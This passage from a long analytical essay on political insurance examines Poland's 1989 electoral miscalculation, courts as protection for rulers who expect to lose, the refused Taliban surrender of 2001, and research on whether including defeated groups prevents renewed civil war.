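The insurance argument depends on whether the institutions would still protect the United States after it had lost its lead. Their record since 1945 cannot settle this, because the United States has been the strongest member for almost all of that time. By the time Ikenberry returned to the argument in *Reflections on After victory* (2019), China was rising, which could eventually provide such a test. The United States had also fought the Iraq War and, under the Trump administration, begun what Ikenberry calls a "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. When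 a dominant party disregards the rules, its rivals have less reason to follow them after it weakens.

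## Do rulers who write the rules insure themselves against losing?

Ruling parties lose elections more often than great powers lose their lead, so domestic politics offers many more chances to see whether the rules a strong party writes still protect it once it is weak. In Poland in 1989, the ruling party overestimated its strength so badly that it lost power within months of signing an agreement meant to keep it in power.

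### The Round Table

Poland's communist party crushed the independent trade union Solidarity under martial law in December 1981. By 1988 the economy was failing and there had been two waves of strikes. The party's reformers, led by General Wojciech Jaruzelski, decided to negotiate. Drawing on interviews with most of the leading figures, Hayden concludes in *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* that the reformers did not intend to give up power. They feared economic collapse, thought Solidarity was weak, and wanted it to share responsibility for painful reforms. At this stage they were making concessions mainly to reduce resistance rather than to insure themselves against defeat.

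The Round Table talks ran from 6 February to 5 April 1989. The agreement reserved 299 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, for the party and its allies. Candidates from outside this coalition could compete for the other 161. A new Senate would have 100 seats, all open, and the two houses together would elect a president with wide powers. Fully competitive elections would follow in 1993.

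The party's own quota was only about 38% of the Sejm. The remaining reserved seats belonged to its longtime satellites, the Peasant Party, the Democratic Party and some small Catholic groups. *The Tailor of Marrakech* (Taagepera and Kaminski, 2025) reports that Solidarity's firmest demand was that the party not be guaranteed a majority of its own, nor the whole coalition a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds of the Sejm could have overridden the Senate's veto, and the coalition's 65% fell just short. Party negotiators fought hard over this gap of about two percentage points but paid much less attention to the Senate, which they regarded as a talking shop for the opposition.

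The negotiators chose a majority rule for the open seats. A candidate needed more than half of the valid votes to win in the first round. If no one did, the strongest candidates went on to a second round. Voters crossed out the names of the candidates they did not want.

### What the party expected

The party had opinion polls but interpreted them optimistically. In January 1989, about 26% of respondents told the state polling agency that the party served society well or fairly well. By 10 April, only 15% of those willing to state a preference said they would vote for the government coalition. Mieczysław Rakowski, the prime minister, later told Hayden that polls in May had put the party and the Peasants at 14% and Solidarity at 40%. He could not explain why the leaders had assumed that everyone else would vote for them.

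The polls overstated support for the communists. About 30% of people refused to take part, many of them Solidarity supporters who wanted nothing to do with a communist institution. Others answered but did not believe that their answers were secret. Local party secretaries also promised victory in the countryside, where turnout had always been high, partly because officials let one person vote for a whole family. The leaders expected the Catholic Church to stay neutral because they had allowed it to build so many churches, but priests campaigned for Solidarity.

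Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the party's ruling Politburo, recalled that the leaders counted on 50% to 60% of the vote and that party headquarters expected 64 of the 100 Senate seats. One senior official warned colleagues not to do so well that they marginalised Solidarity. But Stanisław Ciosek, a leading negotiator, remembered polls that pointed to an even result.

After two rounds of voting in June, the seats were divided as follows:

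| | Party and its allies | Solidarity | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved Sejm seats | 299 | 0 | 0 |
| Open Sejm seats | 0 | 161 | 0 |
| Senate | 0 | 99 | 1 |

Solidarity won about 70% of the votes and the party about 25%. The leadership also lost seats that nobody else was contesting. It had put 35 prominent people on an unopposed national list, but each needed more than half of the valid votes, and the rules provided no second round for the list. Solidarity supporters crossed out the names, and only two of the 35 were elected. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Central Committee Secretariat Meeting* (1989) records the party leadership's dismay the next day. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a future president of Poland, said that party members had crossed out the party's candidates too.

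The coalition still held 65% of the Sejm, but over the summer the Peasants and Democrats changed sides. The party's nominee for prime minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, could not form a government, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity formed one instead. In a February memorandum, the party had noted that the Peasants, Democrats, independents and opposition would together have enough seats to form a government, and had presented this possibility as evidence that it took elections seriously.

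### A rule that would have limited the damage

Under the single transferable vote (STV), each district elects several representatives and voters rank the candidates. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which is just over the total vote divided by one more than the number of seats. With 400 voters and four seats, the quota is 81, just over 400 divided by 5. At most four candidates can reach it.

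When a candidate has more votes than the quota, the surplus passes to those voters' next choices. If seats remain and nobody else has reached the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those votes pass to the next choices too. This continues until all the seats are full. A group with 81 loyal voters can therefore elect one representative even if the other 319 oppose it.

Suppose four towns have 100 voters each. The ruling party expects to win 60, 55, 45 and 40 votes in them, but its support in every town turns out to be 20 votes lower. If all voters rank their own side's candidates first, the party wins these seats:

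| | Party's total vote | Majority rule, one seat per town | STV, four seats together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the party expects | 200 of 400 | 2 | 2 |
| What happens | 120 of 400 | 0 | 1 |

Under STV, the party's 120 votes fill one quota and the opposition's 280 fill three. Under majority rule, the party wins no seats because it is the smaller side in every town.

In this example, the party expects two seats under either rule, so it would give up nothing by choosing the one that insures it against being wrong. Poland's leaders may have been in a similar position. Hayden reports that on the party's own estimates of its support, different electoral laws would have produced similar results, and that this was one reason it did not choose between them carefully. A party that expects to do equally well under two rules should choose the one under which it would do better if its estimate is wrong.

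Proportional rules sometimes require a party to give up more of the seats it expects to win. A party that expected 55 votes in every town would expect all four seats under majority rule but only two under STV. If its total vote fell to 120, it would still win one seat under STV. A party that cares only about its average number of seats would do better under STV only if the chance of error were above two in three.

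The leaders' hopes for the Senate fall between these cases. They expected 64 seats under majority rule. If they also expected 55% of the vote, they would have expected about 55 seats under a proportional rule. Werblan thought a proportional rule would leave them with about 30 seats if the vote went badly, whereas majority rule left them with none. Choosing it would have meant giving up nine seats to protect 30, which breaks even if the chance that their forecast was wrong is about 23%. The national security officials in Friedman's survey were wrong more often than that when they were certain.

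### Ignorance or wishful thinking?

In *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, Kaminski (1999) concludes that the party agreed to the elections because it overestimated its support, and that the single transferable vote (STV) would have been acceptable to both sides and critically better for the communists. Taagepera and Kaminski estimate that the old regime would have held about 72% to 75% of the Sejm under STV, which implies winning 32 to 46 of the 161 open seats. Solidarity had little reason to object to STV, since it did not expect a landslide either.

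Taagepera and Kaminski blame the party's mistake on a lack of expertise. One of its negotiators asked a leading Polish scholar of voting for help, and the scholar refused in crude language. The party did have reasons to avoid the more familiar proportional systems, in which people vote for party lists. Lists would have required it to register rival parties, and it wanted to run television personalities who might be more popular than the party itself. The single transferable vote (STV) would have met both concerns, because people vote for individuals. Estonia's communists, who also feared party labels, accepted it for a 1990 election.

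Hayden gives more weight to the advice the leaders received and ignored. Werblan wrote to Rakowski on 17 March that majority rule would give the opposition nearly every seat with 65% to 70% of the vote. He recommended proportional lists, which he thought would give the party about a third of the Senate. Stanisław Gebethner, a constitutional expert on the government side, submitted a similar plan. A Politburo member told him that the provincial secretaries expected to win under majority rule, and that the party would trust their political instinct. Jerzy Wiatr, another adviser, suggested giving each voter a single vote in provinces that elected two senators, so that the party's candidate could win a seat by coming second.

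These accounts are compatible. The leaders had no expert to tell them about STV, but they had been told that majority rule could wipe them out and that proportional rules would not. Werblan himself blamed wishful thinking. Better technical advice might not have helped much, because leaders who expected to win had no reason to study what would happen if they lost.

Indifference to seats doesn't explain the communists' choice either. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, examined five changes to Poland's electoral system between 1989 and 2001, using polls, parliamentary records and interviews. Parties tended to support the laws they expected to win them the most seats. The communists seem to have wanted seats too, but they were wrong about how to win them.

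### Saved or only delayed?

A better rule would have made the defeat less humiliating. Jaruzelski called losing the Senate by 99 to 1 "a psychological knockout" and thought 70 seats for Solidarity would have had a different effect. With at least 72% of the Sejm, the coalition could also have overridden the Senate if it had stayed together.

But it might not have stayed together. Even if the party itself had won all 46 extra seats in the more favourable estimate, it would have held only about 221 of the 460 seats, roughly ten short of a majority. It would still have needed its allies, and they might have left a party with a quarter of the vote. A milder defeat would have given them less reason to leave, but no electoral formula could have guaranteed that they would stay.

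The economic crisis would also have continued, and fully free elections were only four years away. STV could plausibly have kept the communists in government for some of that time, which might have mattered a great deal because other regimes were watching Poland that year. It is harder to see how STV could have preserved one-party rule. Some Polish critics of the Round Table thought the system would have crumbled even without a compromise, but Kennedy (2002) replies that they tend to overlook how violent the change might have been.

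The communist party lost its monopoly on power, but the settlement did give it some protection. Jaruzelski became president by a single vote, and Kiszczak stayed on for a time as interior minister under Mazowiecki. In 1993 a reformed successor to the party won the parliamentary elections.

Fear of a backlash was another reason for this restraint. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*, opposition leaders worried that excluding the party completely could provoke hardliners to act, perhaps with help from Poland's Warsaw Pact neighbours or the Soviet Union. The communists were weak at the polls, but they still controlled the army and police. The opposition might have shown much less restraint towards a party without such forces, even under the same agreement.

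### Courts and voting rules as political insurance

In *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994), the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer argues that politicians tolerate judges they cannot control if they expect elections to continue and do not expect to win all of them. Independent judges obstruct a party while it governs, but they also obstruct its opponents when they govern. Japan's Liberal Democrats had won for decades, so they had little use for this protection, and Ramseyer argues that they kept judges obedient by controlling their careers.

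Tom Ginsburg applied the idea to constitutional courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. Judicial review is the power of judges to strike down laws and government acts that violate the constitution. A party that loses an election can no longer block a law in parliament, but it may still challenge that law in court. Parties unsure who will win therefore have a reason to create strong courts when writing the constitution.

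The political scientist Carles Boix makes a related argument about elections in *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999). As more workers gained the vote in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Europe's established parties faced growing socialist movements. Where the socialists were strong and no established party was clearly best placed to beat them, the established parties tended to adopt proportional representation, under which each could survive as a minority. They had less reason to change the rules where one established party was dominant or the socialists were weak.

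Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish three kinds of political insurance: protection for politicians personally, for their policies and for their access to power. One institution may not provide all three. A court could shield former ministers from prosecution while upholding every law their successors passed. Poland's communists protected themselves better than they protected their system. Any of these protections can fail if the new rulers are strong enough to replace the judges or rewrite the constitution.

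### Do politicians behave this way?

The broadest test is *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), for which Ginsburg and Versteeg collected data on constitutional review in 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between countries and for countries' influence on one another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence for the rival explanations of federalism, international norms and the spread of ideas.

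The pattern may extend to rulers who do not face fair elections. Davis (2025), in *The 'Case' for Independent Courts*, estimated autocrats' risk of losing office in each year and found that their courts tended to be more independent when the risk was higher. Davis argues that autocrats at higher risk want protection from reprisals after they leave. There is some evidence that courts can provide it, since leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004 were more likely to escape punishment in countries with independent courts. Such countries may have treated former leaders better for other reasons too.

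Critics object that fear of losing can instead make rulers less willing to accept independent courts. Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* compared 97 democracies and found that stronger political competition went with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent ones in developing democracies. One explanation, from *Judges and Politicians*, is that in regimes that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, weak governments need obedient judges more than strong ones do, because favourable rulings can help them stay in power.

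*Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* compares Russian and Ukrainian court decisions in disputes over who could run for parliament. Ukraine's politics were more competitive, but its courts were less independent. A government that expects to lose can insure itself against defeat or use its remaining power to prevent defeat, and the second option is more tempting where nobody can stop the government.

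Independent courts may also arise without anyone planning for defeat. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* argues that when many parties share a legislature, they struggle to pass laws, and judges become more likely to step in. Competition and judicial independence would then rise together even if no politician had thought about insurance, so a correlation between them is weak evidence of motive. Evidence of what politicians expected is more useful, and some exists for Argentina. Its revised 1994 constitution promised stronger courts, but according to *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*, the governing Peronists carried out the reforms only once they thought they were unlikely to stay in power.

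### The confident do not buy

If the political insurance theory is right, it poses a problem for the case for inclusive settlements, because the parties that most need insurance are among the least likely to seek it. The Peronists insured themselves because they could see defeat coming. A party that wrongly believes it has the advantage does not expect to lose, so it has the same reasons to refuse insurance as a party whose advantage is real.

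The evidence on courts therefore shows only that some rulers protect themselves when they know they are at risk, not that overconfident rulers can be persuaded to do so. A former Politburo member gave Poland's communists a specific warning and a remedy, but they thought the warning too gloomy to believe.

It may be more persuasive to show rulers that their confidence has a poor basis. Kaminski did this for Polish parties in *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (2002), which covers the electoral reforms of 1989 to 1993. The parties were trying to maximise their seats, but they supported the law that would later have given them the most seats only about as often as they supported its closest competitor. The reasons included poor technical knowledge, biased polls, changes in what voters wanted, and new parties and coalitions that formed after the law passed.

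The parties that grew out of Solidarity were among those who miscalculated. Before the 1993 election, the extremely fragmented parliament elected in 1991 passed a new electoral law that was less favourable to small parties. The parties of the right overestimated their support and ran separately. They won about 32% of the votes but only 8% of the seats, and the former communists returned to power.

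Parties that choose electoral laws no better than a coin toss may still have reason to reject a proportional system that would disadvantage them. Choosing the wrong law may lose a party only a few seats, and some manipulation succeeds. In 1991 one Polish party gained an estimated seven seats by setting up decoy parties and collecting their votes. Kaminski also found that parties became much better at choosing laws over time. The case for insurance is therefore strongest when a country is writing its first rules for competitive elections, because parties have no past results to check their confidence against.

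## Do settlements that include the defeated last longer?

Poland's communists lost to an opponent whose support they had underestimated. In Afghanistan in 2001, the United States misjudged an opponent it had already beaten. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had captured Kabul in 1996, offered to surrender in exchange for amnesty. The United States refused, and twenty years later the Taliban retook the country. Some former officials now regret the refusal, and several studies of civil war seem to support their view. Other research suggests that peace is more likely to last when one side wins outright.

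### Afghanistan after the victory

The United States started bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001 because the Taliban would not hand over Osama bin Laden, whose al-Qaeda organisation had carried out the 11 September attacks. On the ground it relied on the Northern Alliance, a coalition of mostly Tajik and Uzbek forces. Cohen, Preble and Toft (2023), in *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory*, describe how Taliban resistance largely collapsed once the Alliance took the northern city of Mazar-e-Sharif. Kabul soon fell, and nearly half of the Taliban's 60,000 fighters were killed, wounded or captured.

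On 20 November the United Nations envoy Francesco Vendrell announced talks on a new government, to which the UN had not invited the Taliban. PBS NewsHour's *Anti-Taliban Groups Agree to Attend U.N. Meetings in Berlin* (2001) quotes him as saying the Taliban was "on the verge of collapse". The talks took place near Bonn, where delegates signed a plan on 5 December for an interim government led by Hamid Karzai, a new constitution and elections. Brooking (2022), in *Why Was a Negotiated Peace Always Out of Reach in Afghanistan?*, finds no sign that anyone had even suggested inviting the Taliban. Brooking, who was at Bonn as a British official, says diplomats expected Karzai, a southern tribal figure, to represent the Pashtuns, the ethnic group in which the Taliban had its roots.

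On the day of the signing, a Taliban delegation went to see Karzai. Its leaders were the defence minister, Mullah Obaidullah, and Tayeb Agha, a close aide to the Taliban's supreme leader, Mullah Omar. They agreed to give up their weapons and not resist the new government. Karzai announced the next day that the Taliban would surrender the provinces of Kandahar, Helmand and Zabul, and that its members could go home under an amnesty. Omar would be safe only if he condemned terrorism.

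The American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had already said in November that the United States "is not inclined to negotiate surrenders". On 6 December a reporter asked whether Omar could live in dignity in Afghanistan. Rumsfeld said no, and hinted that the United States would stop working with Afghans who obstructed its goals. Two days later Karzai said Omar must stand trial. According to Cohen and colleagues, two journalists say Karzai told them about an angry call from Rumsfeld, but Karzai denied in 2021 that the Americans had put pressure on him.

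The deal was already in trouble for another reason. On 7 December a warlord named Gul Agha Sherzai drove into Kandahar with hundreds of men, although Karzai had asked him to let someone else take over the city. Both men had American special forces with them. One of Karzai's American advisers asked whether he wanted to start a civil war, and Karzai let Sherzai become governor.

In early 2002 the Taliban's former foreign minister, Wakil Ahmed Mutawakil, proposed a political party of former Taliban who would support Karzai. Vice President Dick Cheney rejected the idea, and American forces held Mutawakil at Bagram air base until late 2003. When other Taliban figures made approaches in 2003 and 2004, the Bush administration gave the Afghan government a list of people it must not contact.

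The Taliban recovered in Pakistan and fought its way back. In February 2020 it signed an agreement with the United States on the withdrawal of American troops. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement. Brooking writes that this government then overestimated its strength and made no concessions that could have advanced its talks with the Taliban. In August 2021 the Afghan president fled and the Taliban took full control. The winners of 2001 and the government they created had both overestimated their advantage over the Taliban.

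### Would an amnesty have prevented the war?

Cohen and colleagues think the outcome could have been very different if the United States had been flexible. A formal surrender would have ended the Taliban's claim to be the government and reassured its fighters that they had a future under Karzai. They also argue that Washington was wrong to treat the Taliban and al-Qaeda as one enemy, because the Taliban mostly wanted to rule Afghanistan while al-Qaeda wanted a worldwide war against the United States. Many former Taliban ministers, governors and commanders did surrender or defect to Karzai's government, so the wish to make peace extended beyond a few negotiators.

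It is less clear that the movement as a whole had made a firm offer. In the journalist Bette Dam's reconstruction, Omar pleaded for a guerrilla war before leaving the decision to Obaidullah. The Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan said Taliban fighters would hand their weapons to tribal elders, not to Karzai. The terms are also uncertain. Barnett Rubin, who worked with the UN's political team, recalls in a Deccan Herald article that the Taliban asked only for amnesty. Brooking reports Tayeb Agha's version, in which the Taliban also wanted vehicles, security for its leaders and its own nominees as governors of the three provinces.

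No one can show that the Taliban would have kept the bargain, either. Brooking interprets its offers as an attempt to survive and hold on to some positions, so it might have broken its promises once it regained strength. Pakistan made that easier, because any commander who disliked the settlement could have gone there. James Dobbins, an American diplomat at Bonn, says Pakistan had abandoned the Taliban government but not the movement itself, which could recruit, train and raise money in Pakistan.

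Other Afghans might have refused to share power with the Taliban. "Frankly, if the Taliban had been invited, no one else would have come," Dobbins says of Bonn. After Karzai announced his deal, a Northern Alliance security official said that his side would not follow a leader who supported Omar. By including the Taliban, the United States might therefore have lost the forces that had won the ground war. This is a strong objection to giving the Taliban seats at Bonn, but a weaker one to an amnesty for men who went home, since that would have taken no ministries away from the Alliance.

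Much else went wrong after 2001. American troops raided villages, sometimes killed civilians, and worked with warlords whose abuses in the 1990s had helped the Taliban to power. The White House initially proposed $151 million in aid for 2003, including $1 million for the new Afghan army. That army had about 16,000 soldiers in 2004, although planners had envisaged up to 70,000. These mistakes might have produced an insurgency even if the Taliban had received an amnesty. But excluding the Taliban led to some of them. Most al-Qaeda fighters had died or fled, so the raids mostly hit former Taliban and their neighbours. A settlement would have given the Americans less reason to attack them.

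### What Washington could have known

Dobbins says he thought at the time that the Taliban were too badly beaten to ever come back. Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the American military, says that "we were hugely overconfident in 2001" and that Americans wanted revenge. Both men were speaking after the Taliban had won, when it was easy to see the refusal as a mistake. Dobbins also says it took five years to notice that Pakistan was still helping the Taliban. An official in December 2001 could have suspected this, but could not have known how much help would come, that the United States would invade Iraq, or that the war would last twenty years.

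Officials knew about the surrender offer because Karzai had announced it to reporters. They could also have known that strong sides often fail, since Arreguín-Toft had published his study of unequal wars that year. If they had started from the failure rate of nearly 30% that he found, they could have justified giving up about 17% of what was at stake for a settlement with half coverage. But they had no basis for estimating how much coverage a settlement would provide.

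Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told Cohen and colleagues that removing the Taliban was meant to warn other governments against sponsoring terrorists. Letting Omar live quietly in Kandahar would have weakened that warning, regardless of the Taliban's strength. A settlement that included him would therefore have meant giving up more than a few vehicles and governorships, though an amnesty for ordinary members that excluded Omar would have preserved most of the deterrent.

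### Exclusion and rebellion

Afghanistan is a single case, and no one can know how it would have gone with an amnesty. In *Why Peace Fails* (2012), Call examined 15 civil wars that resumed after apparently ending and 27 that did not. He combined statistical analysis with case studies and concluded that political exclusion explained the relapses far better than poverty, natural resources or weak states did.

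Eleven of the fifteen relapses fit Call's argument. In some, such as Sudan, the government had gone back on a promise of territorial autonomy, so the problem was a broken settlement rather than the lack of one. Call lists four exceptions: Lebanon, Mali, Nicaragua and Peru. In Lebanon and Mali, power-sharing itself failed. People who judge how a government treated its former enemies also usually know whether war returned, which may bias their judgement.

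A much larger study starts with groups instead of wars. For Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, nearly a hundred experts helped to record which politically relevant ethnic groups held executive power in each year from 1946 to 2005. The authors then counted how often an armed conflict, with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, began in a group's name:

| Group's position | Years observed | Conflicts begun | Rate per year |
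|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discriminated against | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared separatist territory | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Cederman and colleagues give an overall rebellion rate of 0.66% for excluded groups and 0.23% for included ones. The second figure understates the rate for included groups because it counts those that ran the government almost alone and so, by definition, could not rebel against it. Without them, the rate for included groups is 0.33%, half the rate for excluded ones. Cederman and colleagues left these groups out of their regressions, which adjusted for the country's wealth and population and each group's size and history of conflict. In those regressions, excluded groups were about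 three times as likely to rebel as included ones.

Groups whose position had worsened within the previous two years were more likely to rebel than groups that simply lacked power, and about five times as likely as included groups. This suggests that a victor who has just driven a group from government faces a higher risk of rebellion, though few of the groups in the study were in that situation. The study measures new conflicts of all kinds, and it doesn't test whether a defeated enemy would accept a share of power.

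### Deals that leave some rebels out

A government with several armed opponents can make peace with some and keep fighting the others. In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) studied what happens next by following 82 peace agreements from 40 internal conflicts after the Cold War, up to 2004. She used a hazard model, which estimates how conditions raise or lower the risk that peace ends in a given year.

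When an agreement left out at least one rebel group, the risk of renewed fighting somewhere in the conflict was 84% higher than when it included them all. The extra violence came from the groups that had not signed, which were twice as likely to fight the government as those that had. Nilsson estimates that peace lasted about two years with a group that had not signed and eight years with one that had. Groups that signed were no more likely to return to war when others stayed out than when every group signed.

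In Colombia, the rebel group EPL signed an agreement in 1991 and stayed below the threshold for armed conflict until 2004, although two larger groups, FARC and ELN, kept fighting throughout. This suggests that a dominant party can get some protection from one rival without having to satisfy all of them, but a partial deal doesn't protect it from the rivals left out.

The 84% figure stopped being statistically significant when Nilsson counted the warring parties differently. The difference between signatories and non-signatories may also reflect the groups as much as the agreements, since a group that is tired of fighting is more likely to sign. Ghais's study of Chad and the Philippines, as summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, suggests that talks can themselves change a group. Rebels whom governments admitted to negotiations appeared to moderate their positions and remain committed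 to what they had agreed.

### Victory or settlement

*Ending Civil Wars* (Toft 2010), a statistical study of civil wars from 1940 to 2002, presents the main challenge to inclusion. It reports that wars ended by negotiated settlement were more likely to restart than wars that one side won, and that rebel victories were the most secure. *Peace Settlements May Do More Harm Than Good* (Duck of Minerva 2010), a blog post about a policy brief on the research, reports that among 137 wars up to 2007, those that ended in a settlement were twice as likely to restart as those that ended in victory.

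Settlements account for only a fifth of civil war endings, according to an earlier paper, Toft's *Peace through Security*. If the same was true of the 137 wars, the doubled risk is based on about 27 settlements, and a different outcome in a few of them could change it noticeably.

Toft and Call seem to disagree because they compare different things. Toft compares wars by how they ended, while Call looks at how the government treated its former enemies afterwards. A government can win outright and then give the losers posts, local autonomy or an amnesty. Toft also co-wrote the paper that criticises the United States for refusing the Taliban's surrender. That criticism is compatible with Toft's position on how wars end, because accepting the surrender would have been a victory followed by inclusion.

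Nilsson's and Toft's findings are also compatible. Nilsson looked only at conflicts that had produced an agreement, so she compared complete deals with partial ones, not with victories. She found that the risk of renewed fighting was about half as high after agreements with some form of power-sharing as after those without. That could be true even if settlements as a whole did worse than victories.

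Call's view of how dangerous exclusion is may still conflict with the fact that peace after a victory lasts well on average. If Call is right, victors who exclude the losers should often return to war. Perhaps many victors include some of the losers, or perhaps many losers are too damaged to fight again. Researchers could decide between these explanations if they grouped victories by how the winner treated the loser.

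### Why raw comparisons mislead

Whether winners include the losers usually depends on how decisively they won. A side that has crushed its enemy can exclude it, while a side that cannot win may have to share power. Brooking uses the political scientist I. William Zartman's theory that wars become ready for negotiation when the parties see themselves in a stalemate that hurts them all. Settlements therefore tend to follow wars in which both sides can still fight, and those wars are likely to restart whatever the terms.

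Suppose there are 100 decisive victories and 100 stalemates, and that including the other side lowers the risk of renewed war after both. Most victors exclude and most stalemated parties include:

| | Other side included | Other side excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive victories | 2 of 20 wars return (10%) | 16 of 80 return (20%) |
| Stalemates | 32 of 80 return (40%) | 12 of 20 return (60%) |
| All wars | 34 of 100 return | 28 of 100 return |

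In this invented example, inclusion always makes war less likely, but anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it makes war more likely. Toft's comparison of settlements with victories could have the same problem. Controlling for how strong each side still was helps, but researchers can rarely measure that well.

Selection can also make inclusion look more effective than it is, because governments may give posts to groups they trust and shut out those they expect to rebel. Cederman and colleagues address part of this problem by recording each group's position before any conflict that began in the same year. This keeps them from counting exclusion that punished a rebellion as a cause of it, but a government may have foreseen the rebellion long before and excluded the group for that reason.

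The top row of the table is the relevant one for a dominant party because an average across all wars doesn't show what inclusion achieves for parties that appear to have won.

### Spoilers inside the settlement

Inclusion can also give an enemy the means to wreck the settlement. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman defines "spoilers" as leaders and parties who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Some openly attack the agreement from outside, while others sign it and work against it from within, usually in secret.

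How to treat spoilers depends on what they want. According to GSDRC's summary of *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, concessions can work with spoilers who have limited aims, if the other parties set clear limits on what they will give. Greedy spoilers will settle only when war becomes damaging enough to them. Total spoilers will not accept any compromise, so the other parties gain nothing by giving them a share of power. According to a chapter in *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), even perfectly designed power-sharing is useless if one party does not want to share power.

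Washington treated the Taliban as total spoilers. On the night of 11 September, CIA director George Tenet told the president's advisers that the Taliban and al-Qaeda were really the same. Stedman warns peacemakers against assuming that a spoiler is acting in good faith, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, the Americans made the opposite mistake. Either mistake could be very damaging, and a dominant party that misjudges its own strength may also misjudge its enemy's aims.

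The spoiler can even be the formerly dominant party. Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, had favoured his own ethnic group for years before pressure for democracy forced him to share power in 1991. His group was still the senior partner, but he and his supporters in the army launched a coup later that year. Cederman and colleagues found 27 conflicts that began in the name of groups with a share of government, ten of them secessionist. Splinter groups started several of the secessionist conflicts, rejecting deals that other members had accepted.

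Shares of power can also become outdated. In Lebanon, the traditional arrangement guaranteed the presidency to the Maronite Christians, and Shiite leaders resented this more as the Shiite population grew. In a companion study, Wimmer, Cederman and Min found that violent infighting is more likely when many competing elites share power in a divided state.

A dominant party can reduce these dangers by choosing what to grant. For example, Taliban members who had gone home unarmed would have had fewer chances to sabotage the government than Taliban generals in the defence ministry.

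### What the record says about premium and coverage

All four studies measure whether fighting starts or returns. That matters to a party seeking insurance, but the party is insuring against its own defeat. When rebels overthrow a government, the peace that follows may be very durable. This is the best kind of ending by Toft's measure, even though it is the disaster the government wanted to insure against.

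The studies contain some evidence about how much power a dominant party needs to share. Groups with regional autonomy and no place in central government began conflicts about as rarely as partners in government did. After adjusting for other differences, Cederman and colleagues estimated a higher risk for the autonomous groups than for senior partners, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. If autonomy works nearly as well, a dominant party could keep control of the central government and still get much of the benefit. It should be prepared to maintain the arrangement, though, because groups that lose power are especially likely to rebel. Withdrawing a share of power may therefore be more dangerous than never having granted it.

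We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how much a government should concede. At 0.66% a year, an excluded group has about a 12% chance of starting a conflict within twenty years. *Civil War Termination* (2013) reports that rebels have taken over the government in one in four wars for central power since 1955. Together, these rates imply roughly a 3% chance that an excluded group will overthrow the government within those twenty years. With half coverage, that risk justifies giving up only about 1.5% of what is at stake, or 4.6% if the reprisal cost d is 1.

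Both figures are for a single average group. Many of the conflicts were small or concerned only one region, which would make 3% too high. But a group that has just lost power or has fought before is far more dangerous than average, which would make 3% too low for a case like the Taliban.

Inclusion might also prevent a war that the government would have won. A group that shares power has a 0.33% chance of starting a conflict each year, or about 6% over twenty years, which is half the risk for an excluded group. If sharing power causes the difference, preventing such wars may be worth more to the government than insurance against being overthrown, but it is a separate benefit that comes from placating opponents.

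There is much less evidence on coverage. To measure it, researchers would need to find governments that shared power with a weaker rival, identify those whose rival later became stronger, and record what the government's supporters kept, which none of these studies does. Nilsson's signatories usually went years without fighting, but she did not separate those that had become stronger than the government from those too weak to fight.

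Afghanistan doesn't provide the missing evidence either. After August 2021 the Taliban gave the former government no share of power, and its members hunted down Afghans who had worked with the United States. These people had excluded the Taliban for twenty years, and their treatment suggests that the risk of reprisals was real. But we can't infer from it how much of their position Karzai's allies would have kept if they had let the Taliban surrender in 2001 and the Taliban had later become stronger anyway.

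## Do generous terms signal weakness and invite challenge?

A settlement that satisfies one rival may encourage others to make demands. Subjects, allies and rivals outside the agreement can see that the dominant party made concessions, and they may conclude that it will make more. The insurance argument is especially open to this objection, because it is a case for generosity by parties that doubt their own strength, and observers who take the offer as a sign of doubt would be right.

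If such a party's advantage is illusory but nobody has noticed, offering terms could also prompt someone to test it.

### Melos and Mytilene

In Thucydides, the Athenian envoys make this objection at Melos, a neutral island that Athens attacked in 416 BC. The Melians had first offered a version of the insurance argument, saying that Athens had an interest in letting people in danger appeal to fairness because others would take terrible revenge if its empire fell. The Athenians replied that they would take that risk. They said that a ruling power such as Sparta was not so terrible to the people it defeated, and that they feared their own subjects more.

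The Melians then asked whether they could stay neutral and be friends. The Athenians refused, saying that "your hostility does not injure us so much as your friendship". Athens' subjects, they said, would see Melian friendship as proof of Athenian weakness and Melian hatred as proof of Athenian power. The Melians warned that other neutral states would see what happened to Melos and turn against Athens before Athens attacked them too.

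The Athenians were partly right about the risk of revenge, since Sparta ultimately spared their city. But the massacre at Melos did not keep their subjects obedient for long. Chios, Miletus and other allies revolted four years later, in 412 BC, after the Athenian defeat in Sicily. They probably cared more about how strong Athens looked then than about how harsh it had been at Melos.

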